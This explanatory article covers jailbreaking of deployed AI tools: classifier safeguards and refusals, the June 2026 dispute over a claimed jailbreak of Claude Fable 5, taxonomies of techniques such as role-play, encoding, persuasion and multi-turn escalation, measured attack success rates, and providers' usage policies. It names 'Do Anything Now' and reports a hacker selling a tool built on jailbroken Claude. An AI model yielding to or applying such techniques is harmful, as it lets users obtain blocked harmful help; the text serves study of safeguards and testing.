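# Jailbreaking of deployed AI tools: how attempts are classified as misuse and what refusals reveal

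## Safeguards, refusals and what counts as a jailbreak

Companies that offer AI systems to the public limit what those systems will do. A chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) can help a programmer repair a website, but without limits it could also help a criminal break into one. Safeguards, or guardrails, are measures that stop, limit or detect harmful use. A refusal is a response that declines a user's request. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block.

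A refusal can involve three parties: the provider, which develops the model and offers access to it; a deployer, which builds the model into a product or gives it to its staff; and the user, who types the request. What each party learns from a refusal depends on which safeguard produced it. Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a good example. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, but the two differ in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have since followed, but the arguments that June led Anthropic to describe Fable 5's safeguards in unusual detail.

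### One request on its way through the system

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks an in-house assistant that runs on Fable 5 to look for security holes in some of the bank's code. Anthropic is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The model itself may refuse, because Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests. The programmer receives such a refusal as a sentence or two of ordinary prose. *Handle streaming refusals*, an Anthropic guide for software developers, lists it as a standard text response, with no code to distinguish it from an answer. The bank can count these refusals only if it keeps the conversations and has a person or program read them.

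Separate safety classifiers, usually smaller AI systems, check the exchange as it happens and can block the request or the answer. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a two-stage design. A lightweight probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. When the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier reads both sides of the conversation. This adds about 1% to the computation. Claude Opus 5, a later model, also has a probe that passes on what it flags, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

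A refusal by a classifier leaves a much clearer record than a refusal by the model itself. The bank's software receives a response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. The response counts as a success, so a bank that monitors only errors will miss it, although input that fails a validation check does produce an error. The programmer sees whatever message the bank has set the assistant to display.

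The explanation given with a refusal calls for some caution, because the refusal shows only that a classifier matched the request to a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* includes a sample cyber refusal whose stated reason is that the request "could enable cyber harm", and warns that benign security work can also trigger this category. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also sells access to Fable 5. The sample refusal in its documentation refers to "violative cyber content" and cites Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with the system. A manager who reads the AWS version could easily mistake it for a finding that the employee broke a rule.

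Often the programmer still gets an answer, because the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 can answer in Fable 5's place when the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that users will be told whenever this happens and that it affects fewer than 5% of sessions. A deployer that connects its own software has to set up the fallback. The response then names the model that answered and lists every attempt, including the refused one. For about an hour afterwards, later messages in the same conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8, and these carry no refusal marker because no model refused them. The bank's records can therefore show only one refusal even if Opus 4.8 gave the programmer twenty answers.

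The article *Behold Mythos!* reported that one of Fable 5's safeguards at launch degraded its answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI instead of refusing them. Anthropic later replaced this safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model, according to the *Claude Fable 5* system card (the company's published account of the model's tests and safeguards).

The provider can still examine a conversation after it ends. Some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. Anthropic therefore began in June 2026 to keep prompts and answers from models of this class for 30 days, even for business customers with whom it had agreed to store nothing. By default no employee can read them, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation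 when, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that businesses objected to the requirement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative the company announced in September. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud account, and automated flags go to the customer's own staff, with no need for anyone at Anthropic to look. OpenAI had announced its own system in August for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the first person to read the programmer's flagged conversation may be a colleague from the bank's security team.

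The last safeguard applies to the account. A provider can restrict or close it, and an employer can withdraw an employee's access. As a financial deterrent, Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale circumvention (deliberately getting around a safeguard, for any purpose). It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, which did not include cyber as of September 2026. Anthropic bills the account holder, even if someone else typed the request.

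### The safety margin and the reach of a jailbreak

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and Anthropic sets them to err toward blocking too much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

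The bank programmer's request may well fall inside the margin. In a more detailed post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four grades, from prohibited to benign. It put searches for weaknesses that other models can already find in the second-lowest grade, where it expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction. It intends to block any search for weaknesses that other widely available models could not find. The programmer cannot know beforehand which kind the code contains. The margins also change over time. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change by Anthropic that lets through many more harmless biology questions, whereas a cyber classifier the company added in late June flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often than before.

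Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory, without reaching the core behaviours that the safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour or a few. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests, though sources differ on how wide. Anthropic's launch announcement defined it as a prompt, script or harness (software that runs the model) that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Three weeks later, *Redeploying Fable 5* required only that it unblock "an entire class of harmful behaviors". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judges universality by whether the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a passage that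 early ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden question, whether about weapons, hacking or sex, to get an answer.

A provider can therefore truthfully say that nobody has found a universal jailbreak while people keep finding smaller ones. At the end of June, Anthropic said this about Fable 5 and that it expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the company held to its "no universal jailbreak" claim and classified the finding that had just alarmed the US government as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". That finding came from researchers at Amazon and led to export controls that took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, though by June 30 Anthropic was describing it as minor.

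### What the word leaves out

In a prompt injection, a third party's text hijacks the system. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant carries them out. The user has not circumvented any safeguards and is often the victim.

Older sources do not separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. A taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divided prompt injection into direct and indirect. Swaney (2024) summarises direct injection as a user entering a prompt that causes unintended or unauthorised actions. NIST classified jailbreaking as direct injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. According to Cisco, an updated version of the taxonomy has a heading for "misuse violations", under which an attacker may prompt a model directly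 to get past its defences, but it keeps direct prompt injection as a technique. Anyone comparing incident counts from different sources has to check how each one uses the terms.

Extracting a system prompt is a separate matter, though people also call it jailbreaking. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a provider or deployer places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from disclosing them. A bank that had put confidential details in its assistant's instructions would want to keep them secret, but a user who extracted them would gain no dangerous capability.

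A jailbreak involves circumvention, so a plain request for something harmful isn't one, even if the model complies. It can still be misuse, in the sense that it breaks the provider's rules. Anthropic distinguishes between a classifier failing to notice dangerous content and a user tricking it with an unusual prompt. Testers measure both. One of Anthropic's outside partners gave Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, some of them plain and some using any of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

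### The dispute of June 2026

Within days of Fable 5's release, "Pliny the Liberator", the pseudonym of a hacker known for jailbreaking new models, announced on X that the model had been "liberated". The announcement raised the question of how much has to fail before the word "jailbreak" applies. The method used several AI agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, and Pliny said it had drawn out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also published screenshots and what purported to be Fable 5's system prompt.

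Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help toward high-risk activities such as developing bioweapons or mounting sophisticated cyberattacks. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused in conversation, a long-known weakness of nearly all language models, but the separate classifiers had stayed active. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

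Pliny uses the term much more broadly. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast interview with the hacker, describes universal jailbreaks as skeleton keys to a model's guardrails, regardless of which guardrail they bypass or how much harm could follow. CNAS, which has no stake in the dispute, defines a jailbreak as wrapping a forbidden prompt in additional content that tricks the system into answering, and it also leaves out harm. The security expert Bruce Schneier took the broad view too in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), where he wrote simply that users had been promised a restriction on cyberattacks and that it had not lasted.

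| What happens | Broad definition (Pliny, CNAS) | Strict definition (Anthropic's reply to Pliny) |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks plainly for something harmful and gets it | Not a jailbreak | Not a jailbreak |
| A user coaxes the model past its own refusal; the classifiers still work and the answer holds only public information | Jailbreak | Not a jailbreak |
| A prompt gets past the classifiers, but only to a task in the safety margin | Jailbreak | Not a jailbreak |
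| A prompt gets past the classifiers and yields real help toward a serious attack | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |

One argument for the strict definition is that people who read that someone has jailbroken a model will tend to assume its protections against weapons work have failed, and by Anthropic's account they had not in this case. But Anthropic based that account on its own review of the screenshots and of recent usage, and it had an obvious interest in the result. The strict definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can call anything a jailbreak until experts have judged how much the output would help an attacker.

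Anthropic broadened this definition before the end of the month. *Redeploying Fable 5* defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counted training the model to decline among those safeguards. The third row of the table became a "minor jailbreak", and help to an attacker became a measure of severity, which seems the better use for it. Under the broader definition, Pliny's screenshots show at most a jailbreak of the model's trained refusals, with little consequence if the information was already public. Even that depends on whether Anthropic wanted the model to refuse, because talking a model out of a mistaken refusal gets the user nothing that the safeguards exist to block.

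The dispute was about the product, and neither definition settles whether Pliny did anything wrong. A jailbreak is a flaw that people can reproduce, rate and try to fix, and it is the same flaw whoever finds it. Anthropic takes reports of such flaws through HackerOne, a platform where researchers disclose security problems. An attempt is something a user does, and judging it requires knowing something about the user's purpose, any permission they had and what they did with the result. Amazon's researchers, for example, got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic then worked with Amazon to review the evidence. Someone who tries to trick the model into writing ransomware and fails has exposed no flaw, but has still tried to do harm. The bank programmer neither found a flaw nor tried to get round anything, but the bank's log may still contain a cyber refusal.

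## How jailbreak techniques are sorted

Role-play, ciphers, flattery and automated trial and error can all lead a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Providers and researchers sort these techniques into families to see which kinds of attack a safeguard misses, and to avoid tests that contain only many versions of one well-known trick. They don't agree on how to sort them. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 papers and built three linked taxonomies, for attacks, defences and model weaknesses.

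The disagreement between taxonomies is clearest when a user combines techniques. In a single message, a user might have a fictional character make the request, encode its key words, and surround it with harmless tasks. How a taxonomy classifies this message depends on the criterion it uses to sort techniques.

### Four ways to divide the same techniques

One option is to look only at the text of the prompt. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, do this for version 0.7 of the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. They use four families:

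- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation, such as a code or a data format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to set its rules aside or to play a character who has none.
- Composition and ordering relies on the arrangement of the parts within a message.

The researchers drafted these families first, then tried to sort attacks from the literature into them, revising the families until each attack fit exactly one. They left out multi-turn conversations, attacks in languages other than English, and prompt injection through documents or tools.

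*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts attacks by the training weakness they exploit. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Its developer then uses a smaller set of examples to train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt suggested two ways this safety training fails. In the first, called competing objectives, a request brings helpfulness into conflict with harmlessness and the model favours helpfulness, for instance because a harmful question looks educational. In the second, called mismatched generalisation, the safety examples never covered something harmful that the model learned from the original text.

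Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, where the safety examples include too little variety for a kind of request and slightly altered versions get through. Their fourth category holds attacks that combine at least two of these weaknesses. Sorting attacks by weakness can suggest a repair. For example, more varied safety examples might close a gap in coverage, though they would not settle a conflict between two goals. But it is harder to sort attacks this way than by their text. The researchers acknowledge that nobody fully understands why safeguards fail against particular attacks, and outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have to infer the weakness from the attack that got through.

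Some jailbreaks unfold over a conversation in which no single message looks harmful. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) covers these as well as single prompts, and sorts techniques into seven families by how the user steers the model. One family is persuasion, which includes appeals to evidence, authority, emotion or urgency, as well as repetition and threats. In the others, the user gives the model a role or a fictional setting, claims special privileges, overloads it with complicated tasks, disguises the text, sets it conflicting goals, or fills the conversation with misleading or increasingly harmful material. The paper calls this last family data poisoning, although the term usually means tampering with a model's training data.

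A defender may care more about which defence failed than about which trick was used. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, model defences as four checkpoints that a harmful exchange has to pass. Two check the request and two check the answer. In each pair, one looks for harmful words and the other considers the text's purpose. The researchers matched 13 techniques to these checkpoints and ran 3,312 tests on three models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

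Disguising the wording of a request made little difference. GPT-5 and Claude complied fully in 3% of these tests, compared with 2% for plain requests, and Gemini in 12%, compared with 11%. Techniques meant to defeat the checks on answers led to full compliance in 24% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and the checkpoint.

The prompts in that group also gave the request a legitimate-sounding purpose, so they attacked the checks on requests too and aren't good evidence that providers check answers badly. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju say the checkpoints are only a way of thinking about the system. Safety training affects a model's behaviour at every stage, and researchers who see only requests and answers can't tell which separate filters a provider runs.

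| What the taxonomy divides by | Categories | Where the three-part message goes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible form of the prompt | Perturbation; encoding abuse; overt carriers; composition and ordering | One family if a single technique dominates; otherwise left out |
| Weakness in training | Competing objectives; mismatched generalisation; lack of robustness; mixed | Probably mixed |
| How the user steers the model | Impersonation and fiction; privilege escalation; persuasion; cognitive overload; obfuscation; conflicting goals; data poisoning | Three labels: impersonation, obfuscation and overload |
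| Defence that fails | Words of the request; purpose of the request; words of the answer; purpose of the answer | Both checks on the request |

### One prompt, one category

Maple and colleagues want every prompt in the MLCommons benchmark to fall into exactly one category. The benchmark is meant to report results for each category separately, so a prompt that belonged to two would count twice. Two laboratories that label the same prompts differently can't compare their results. Comparisons over time also suffer, because a model may seem safer when only the mix of attacks has changed. The researchers also want auditors to be able to check why a test includes some attacks and omits others, since well-known ones such as role-play tend to displace the rest.

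The three-part message shows why this is hard. Under the MLCommons rules, it belongs with its dominant technique, the one that does most to get the request past the safeguards. A tester could look for that technique by removing the character, the encoding and the harmless tasks one at a time to see when the attack fails. But the result might differ between models, or the attack might need two of the parts together. The rules also require a prompt's category to depend only on what an observer can see in it, and nobody can tell from the text alone which part contributes most, so two careful annotators could easily disagree. MLCommons therefore leaves out prompts with no clearly dominant technique and reserves them for future versions.

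That is a large omission if real attackers behave like the volunteers Giarrusso and colleagues recruited. Most of the volunteers' conversations needed more than one label. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296 across 1,364 conversations. The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of the 20 conversations that used it.

Unlike MLCommons, Hong and colleagues give each attack method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations of techniques. When a method with several labels succeeds, however, nobody can tell which technique was responsible. One label per prompt suits a benchmark that has to produce comparable numbers, but several labels seem better for a company's record of what attackers tried.

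### Whether a taxonomy helps detection

The 1,364 conversations came from a contest at Sapienza University of Rome. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The students worked mostly in Italian and used about three adversarial prompts per conversation. Their nine tasks included getting the model to make biased statements, give harmful information and reveal a hidden word.

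The jailbreak attempts succeeded in 185 conversations, or 13.6%. Success rates for the seven families ranged from 9.4% for obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning. Students who asked directly, which does not count as jailbreaking, succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations. Minerva is far smaller than the leading commercial models, so the conversations are more useful as examples of how people attack than as a measure of how often attacks would succeed on other models.

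The researchers then tested whether GPT-5 could recognise the attempts, once with the taxonomy in its instructions and once without. They used 91 successful jailbreaks and left out tasks such as the hidden word, where malicious intent is a matter of opinion. GPT-5 saw only the user's messages and had to name a technique or answer "benign".

With the taxonomy, the share of attempts caught rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. Both times, the same 58 attempts were caught and the same 18 were missed. Another 13 were caught only with the taxonomy, and 2 only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

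The improvement is therefore probably real, but all 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have made GPT-5 better at telling attacks from harmless requests, or it may only have made it more likely to flag any conversation. A provider whose users are mostly harmless would need to know which of these happened.

GPT-5 did much worse when it had to identify the techniques. In this test, it was given both sides of each conversation except the model's final reply. On average, it found 22% of the families that human annotators had marked without the taxonomy, and 26% with it. For the narrower techniques within each family, the taxonomy raised the figure from 14% to 20%. A company that used such a model to fill in the "technique" column of its incident log would get a poor record, even if the model detected most of the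 attacks.

### How often attempts succeed

A jailbreak's success rate should be compared with a baseline, because models answer some harmful requests when a user simply asks. MLCommons uses the resilience gap, which is the drop in a system's safety score between a set of plain prompts and the same prompts rewritten with jailbreak techniques. Version 0.5 of its benchmark introduced the measure. In the version 0.7 paper, Maple and colleagues published a method but did not rank models, because they had not yet established how reliably their automated judges handle each family of attack and thought that comparative scores could mislead.

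Other researchers' published results depend heavily on whether the attacker can learn from refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described an early version of the separate classifiers that now guard its models. The company tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against the model alone, 86% succeeded, compared with 4.4% when classifiers also screened requests and answers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, compared with about 1% for the two-stage system of January 2026. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

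An earlier prototype faced a harder test from people who could adapt their attacks. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak it, but none got answers to all ten forbidden questions with the same jailbreak. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days. Then four entrants did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic noted that the contest made attacks easier than usual because participants could see immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and because the company didn't update the classifiers during the week.

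Recent models show the same contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1. An open model without safety restrictions wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four found the answer harmful.

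| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: the attacker model tries many versions and develops the promising ones | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Revision: it rewrites one prompt after each refusal (partial coverage) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| Persuasion: it rewords the request once, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

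The search figures are the share of requests unlocked over a whole search, so they don't mean that one message in twelve got through. But the searches were short, and about half of the successful ones against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step. The low rates for fixed disguises agree with the earlier partner test, in which 30 public techniques got no harmful cyber help from Fable 5.

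Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall. A single persuasive rewording succeeded against it almost as often as a full search. But Franco used a newer attacker model against it than against the other two, so a better attacker may explain part of the increase. He considers the direction of the change reliable but its exact size uncertain.

Fable 5 did well against search because it often returned an empty reply. It did so for 44% of the search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that drew an answer, search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1.

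Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against search was largely a higher refusal rate. The adjusted figures measure how often a model goes wrong once it has engaged. They are not a fairer ranking, because a refusal does stop an attack and the three models answered different sets of requests. Persuasion still separated the models after the adjustment, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%.

These averages also cover very different harms, from malware and child abuse to insults, copyright infringement and financial advice. For cybersecurity requests, search and persuasion together succeeded in 9.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 but only 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's cyber classifiers may account for some of that difference, but outside tests can't separate their effect from that of the models' training. Franco also did not reproduce all the safeguards of a deployed product,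 such as monitoring, and he expects these would lower the rates.

### Why the rate depends on the judge

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually use another AI model to flag the harmful ones. Results vary widely between these judges. When Franco gave the same 6,840 suspicious answers to five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20% of them harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% harmful.

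The number of judges who must agree that an attempt succeeded can change which model looks worst. If one vote out of five is enough, search and persuasion have a success rate of 10.4% against Opus 4.8 and 9.9% against Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, the rates are 1.4% and 4.1%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

Testers also have to decide how to score partial answers. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found full compliance in 22.6% of their tests. When they also gave one-third credit for answers that leaked a few details and two-thirds credit for answers that gave most of what the user asked for, the rate rose to 52.7%. For GPT-5, the rate for requests with a legitimate-sounding purpose rose from 7% to 62%. Counting only full compliance clearly misses a lot, but the weights are arbitrary. They count three minor leaks as equal to one complete set of instructions, which few security teams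 would accept.

Hong and colleagues found the largest swing by changing only the judge's input. They took saved answers from an attack that disguises a harmful request before sending it to the target model. Their judge was a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful requests, that checks whether an answer carries out a described behaviour. When the researchers gave it the disguised prompt as the description, it marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on which model helped write the disguise. When they gave it the original request, it marked 3% to 18% of the same answers as harmful.

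A judge that sees the disguised prompt may be influenced by the attack's wording, while one that sees the original request may overlook a harmful answer to the altered version. Hong and colleagues prefer a third judge that sees only the answer, which marked 27% to 61% of answers as harmful. They have not yet compared any of the judges with human reviewers, so nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth.

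Some testers avoid such questions by checking only whether an answer opens with a refusal. This is easy but unreliable. When Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing but still supplied the harmful content. The check also counts a harmless or confused answer as a successful jailbreak if the model doesn't refuse.

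A model can also look safer because it fails to understand an attack. In tests by Hong and colleagues, Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain harmful requests, but to only 25% on average after an attack had rewritten them. In some cases it didn't understand the rewritten request. A more capable model might have, so a low success rate for a complicated technique may be weak evidence about the safeguards.

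A published success rate applies to one combination of model, attack, settings and judge. In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments, changing the assistant model that wrote the attack raised the success rate against the same target from 27% to 61%.

A technique label describes only the prompt, and even a perfect judge would assess only the answer. Maple and colleagues classify technique and harm separately because role-play can lead to a privacy violation or to instructions for violence, and several other techniques can lead to the same harm. The user's purpose is separate from both, since a hired tester and a fraudster can send the same message word for word, and all four taxonomies would classify both messages the same way. A manager can learn from a log entry that reads "role-play" how someone got past a safeguard, but not why they did it or what harm could follow.

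## What usage policies forbid, and who may test safeguards

People who use a provider's AI systems accept its usage policy, which lists prohibited uses, and the provider can cut off anyone who breaks it. For *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. He found that the developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules.

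Many prohibitions in usage policies cover harms, such as fraud or weapons development, but a ban on circumventing safeguards applies to a method, so a user can break it without harming anyone. Providers word this ban differently, and several have tightened it since 2024.

### The clauses in force

OpenAI has the shortest wording. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" without any condition about harm or intent, and list both alongside threats and weapons development. Both phrases were already in the October 2025 text, and the latest revision, which deals largely with training other models on OpenAI's answers, did not change them.

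OpenAI's January 2024 policy allowed people to circumvent safeguards in red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) that OpenAI supported, and in research that followed the company's rules on publication. The current policy has no general exception for research, but OpenAI may grant one to a specific partner for a specific use, after considering who the partner is and what safeguards would apply.

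The current text also permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", which is hard to reconcile with the ban on unsolicited testing. This permission appears in the passage on training other models and applies only within that passage's limits. It probably covers measuring how well a model writes code, but a jailbreak benchmark like MLCommons's looks much more like safety testing.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned users from intentionally bypassing restrictions "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Someone who bypassed a restriction to get a harmless answer did not break that rule. The policy as it stood in late November 2026 bans intentionally bypassing or interfering with guardrails without prior authorisation, and instructing the model to produce harmful outputs is now only one example of this.

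Read literally, the clause now forbids jailbreaking even when the answer is harmless. A user could still argue that the clause mentions only jailbreaking that seeks harmful output. As in the old version, the clause includes the word "intentionally", so an accidental jailbreak does not break the rule.

Anthropic also lowered its threshold for restricting accounts. In 2024 it reserved the right to do so if it learned that a user had violated the policy, and now it reserves that right if it suspects that a user may have. But it has also added a sentence saying that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation. The bank programmer whose request drew a cyber refusal could cite that sentence if a manager took the refusal to mean that the programmer had broken the policy.

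SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok chatbot. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August 14, lists "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" among ways of damaging the service, under a broader heading of illegal, harmful and abusive activities. The policy therefore treats jailbreaking as harmful whatever the output. It also forbids circumventing safeguards, except by members of an official red team and people with SpaceXSI's written consent. xAI's earlier text required only an "official blessing."

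Developers who build on Google's Gemini models agree to its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. The December 2024 version prohibited circumventing safety filters, but Google reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighed the harm. The other three providers don't list such grounds for circumventing a safeguard.

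Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, a model it released in 2024 for anyone to download, also barred users from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Such a rule is hard to enforce because Meta can't see what users do with a model that runs on their own machines.

| Policy | What the user may not do | Is it a breach if the answer is harmless? | Whom the provider names | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
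| OpenAI, November 2026 | Circumvent safeguards; test safety unasked | Yes | Anyone using its services | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic, June 2024 (replaced) | Intentionally bypass restrictions in order to get harmful output | No | Individuals, developers, businesses | A use that Anthropic has approved |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Intentionally bypass or interfere with guardrails | Yes, on a literal reading | The same, plus customers of resellers and end users of other companies' products | Prior authorisation |
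| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Jailbreak, prompt adversarially or circumvent safeguards | Yes | Consumers, developers, businesses | Official red team or written consent |

Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits input to Claude, including through another company's product, so it covers the bank programmer, who may never have read it. Other contracts require deployers to pass rules on to their users. A business agreement in xAI's name, undated and hosted outside the company's own site, requires customers to include an acceptable use policy in their agreements with end users. It also forbids using tools to probe or benchmark the service, so a business that wanted to check Grok's safeguards before giving it to staff would need to ask first.

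Anthropic also forbids using Claude to circumvent the guardrails or terms of other services, and it mentions no exception to this rule for authorised work. A team with OpenAI's permission to test a GPT model might still break Anthropic's rules by having Claude write the attacks.

None of these providers defines circumvention in its policy. Few people would call it circumvention if the programmer responded to a refusal by explaining, truthfully, that the bank owns the code. Disguising the task so that the classifier doesn't recognise it is clearly circumvention. Rewording the request until some version gets through falls between the two, and people do this every day with requests that a model has misunderstood.

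An attempt may therefore count as a breach by the user without counting as a flaw in the product. Anthropic at first denied that Pliny's coaxing of Fable 5 was a jailbreak. But if "guardrails" in the usage policy include the model's training to refuse, the coaxing would break the current policy unless Pliny had permission.

### Circumvention as an offence in itself

One reason to forbid jailbreaking itself is that a prompt may show that someone disguised a request, but rarely shows why. If a provider had to prove a harmful purpose before acting, it would have to disprove strangers' claims to be novelists or testers, and often wait until they had done some damage.

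Another reason is that the same jailbreak can work on several services. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers report security flaws to the companies responsible, describes two such jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One affected eight services and the other seven, with almost the same wording each time. The center judged them to be of low severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing or malware.

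The same thing happened with images in July 2026. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that, according to researchers at the security firm Mindgard, a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. A week later, Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models, which buyers could presumably use without knowing how to jailbreak a model themselves.

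Both reasons have limits. Circumvention isn't always easy to see. The prompt that Mindgard tested didn't explicitly ask for sexual or violent content, so a user could send something like it innocently. GPT-5 also missed many of the jailbreaks that Giarrusso and colleagues showed it. A technique that someone tries in private and then forgets doesn't weaken anyone's protection, and a tester who reports one to the provider may improve it for everyone. The concern about spreading best supports a rule against publishing or selling jailbreaks.

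PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had closed a ChatGPT jailbreaking forum with more than 229,000 users, under a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Many of those users moved to the chat service Discord, so the closure may have scattered the techniques more than it suppressed them. The social network X, which offers Grok to its users, changed its terms to ban jailbreaking from January 15, 2026.

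The main objection to banning the method is that the ban covers people who intend no harm. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a character without rules, for a short story or out of curiosity, sends what MLCommons would call an overt carrier. Users who get around a mistaken refusal have an even better excuse, because if their request fell within Fable 5's safety margin, they may obtain only what Anthropic would have been willing to provide.

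Anthropic permits security research on systems that a user owns or has permission to test, so the bank programmer is allowed to look for holes in the bank's code with the bank's approval. The classifier may block this work anyway. Tricking the classifier to get it done is not permitted, even though the work itself is.

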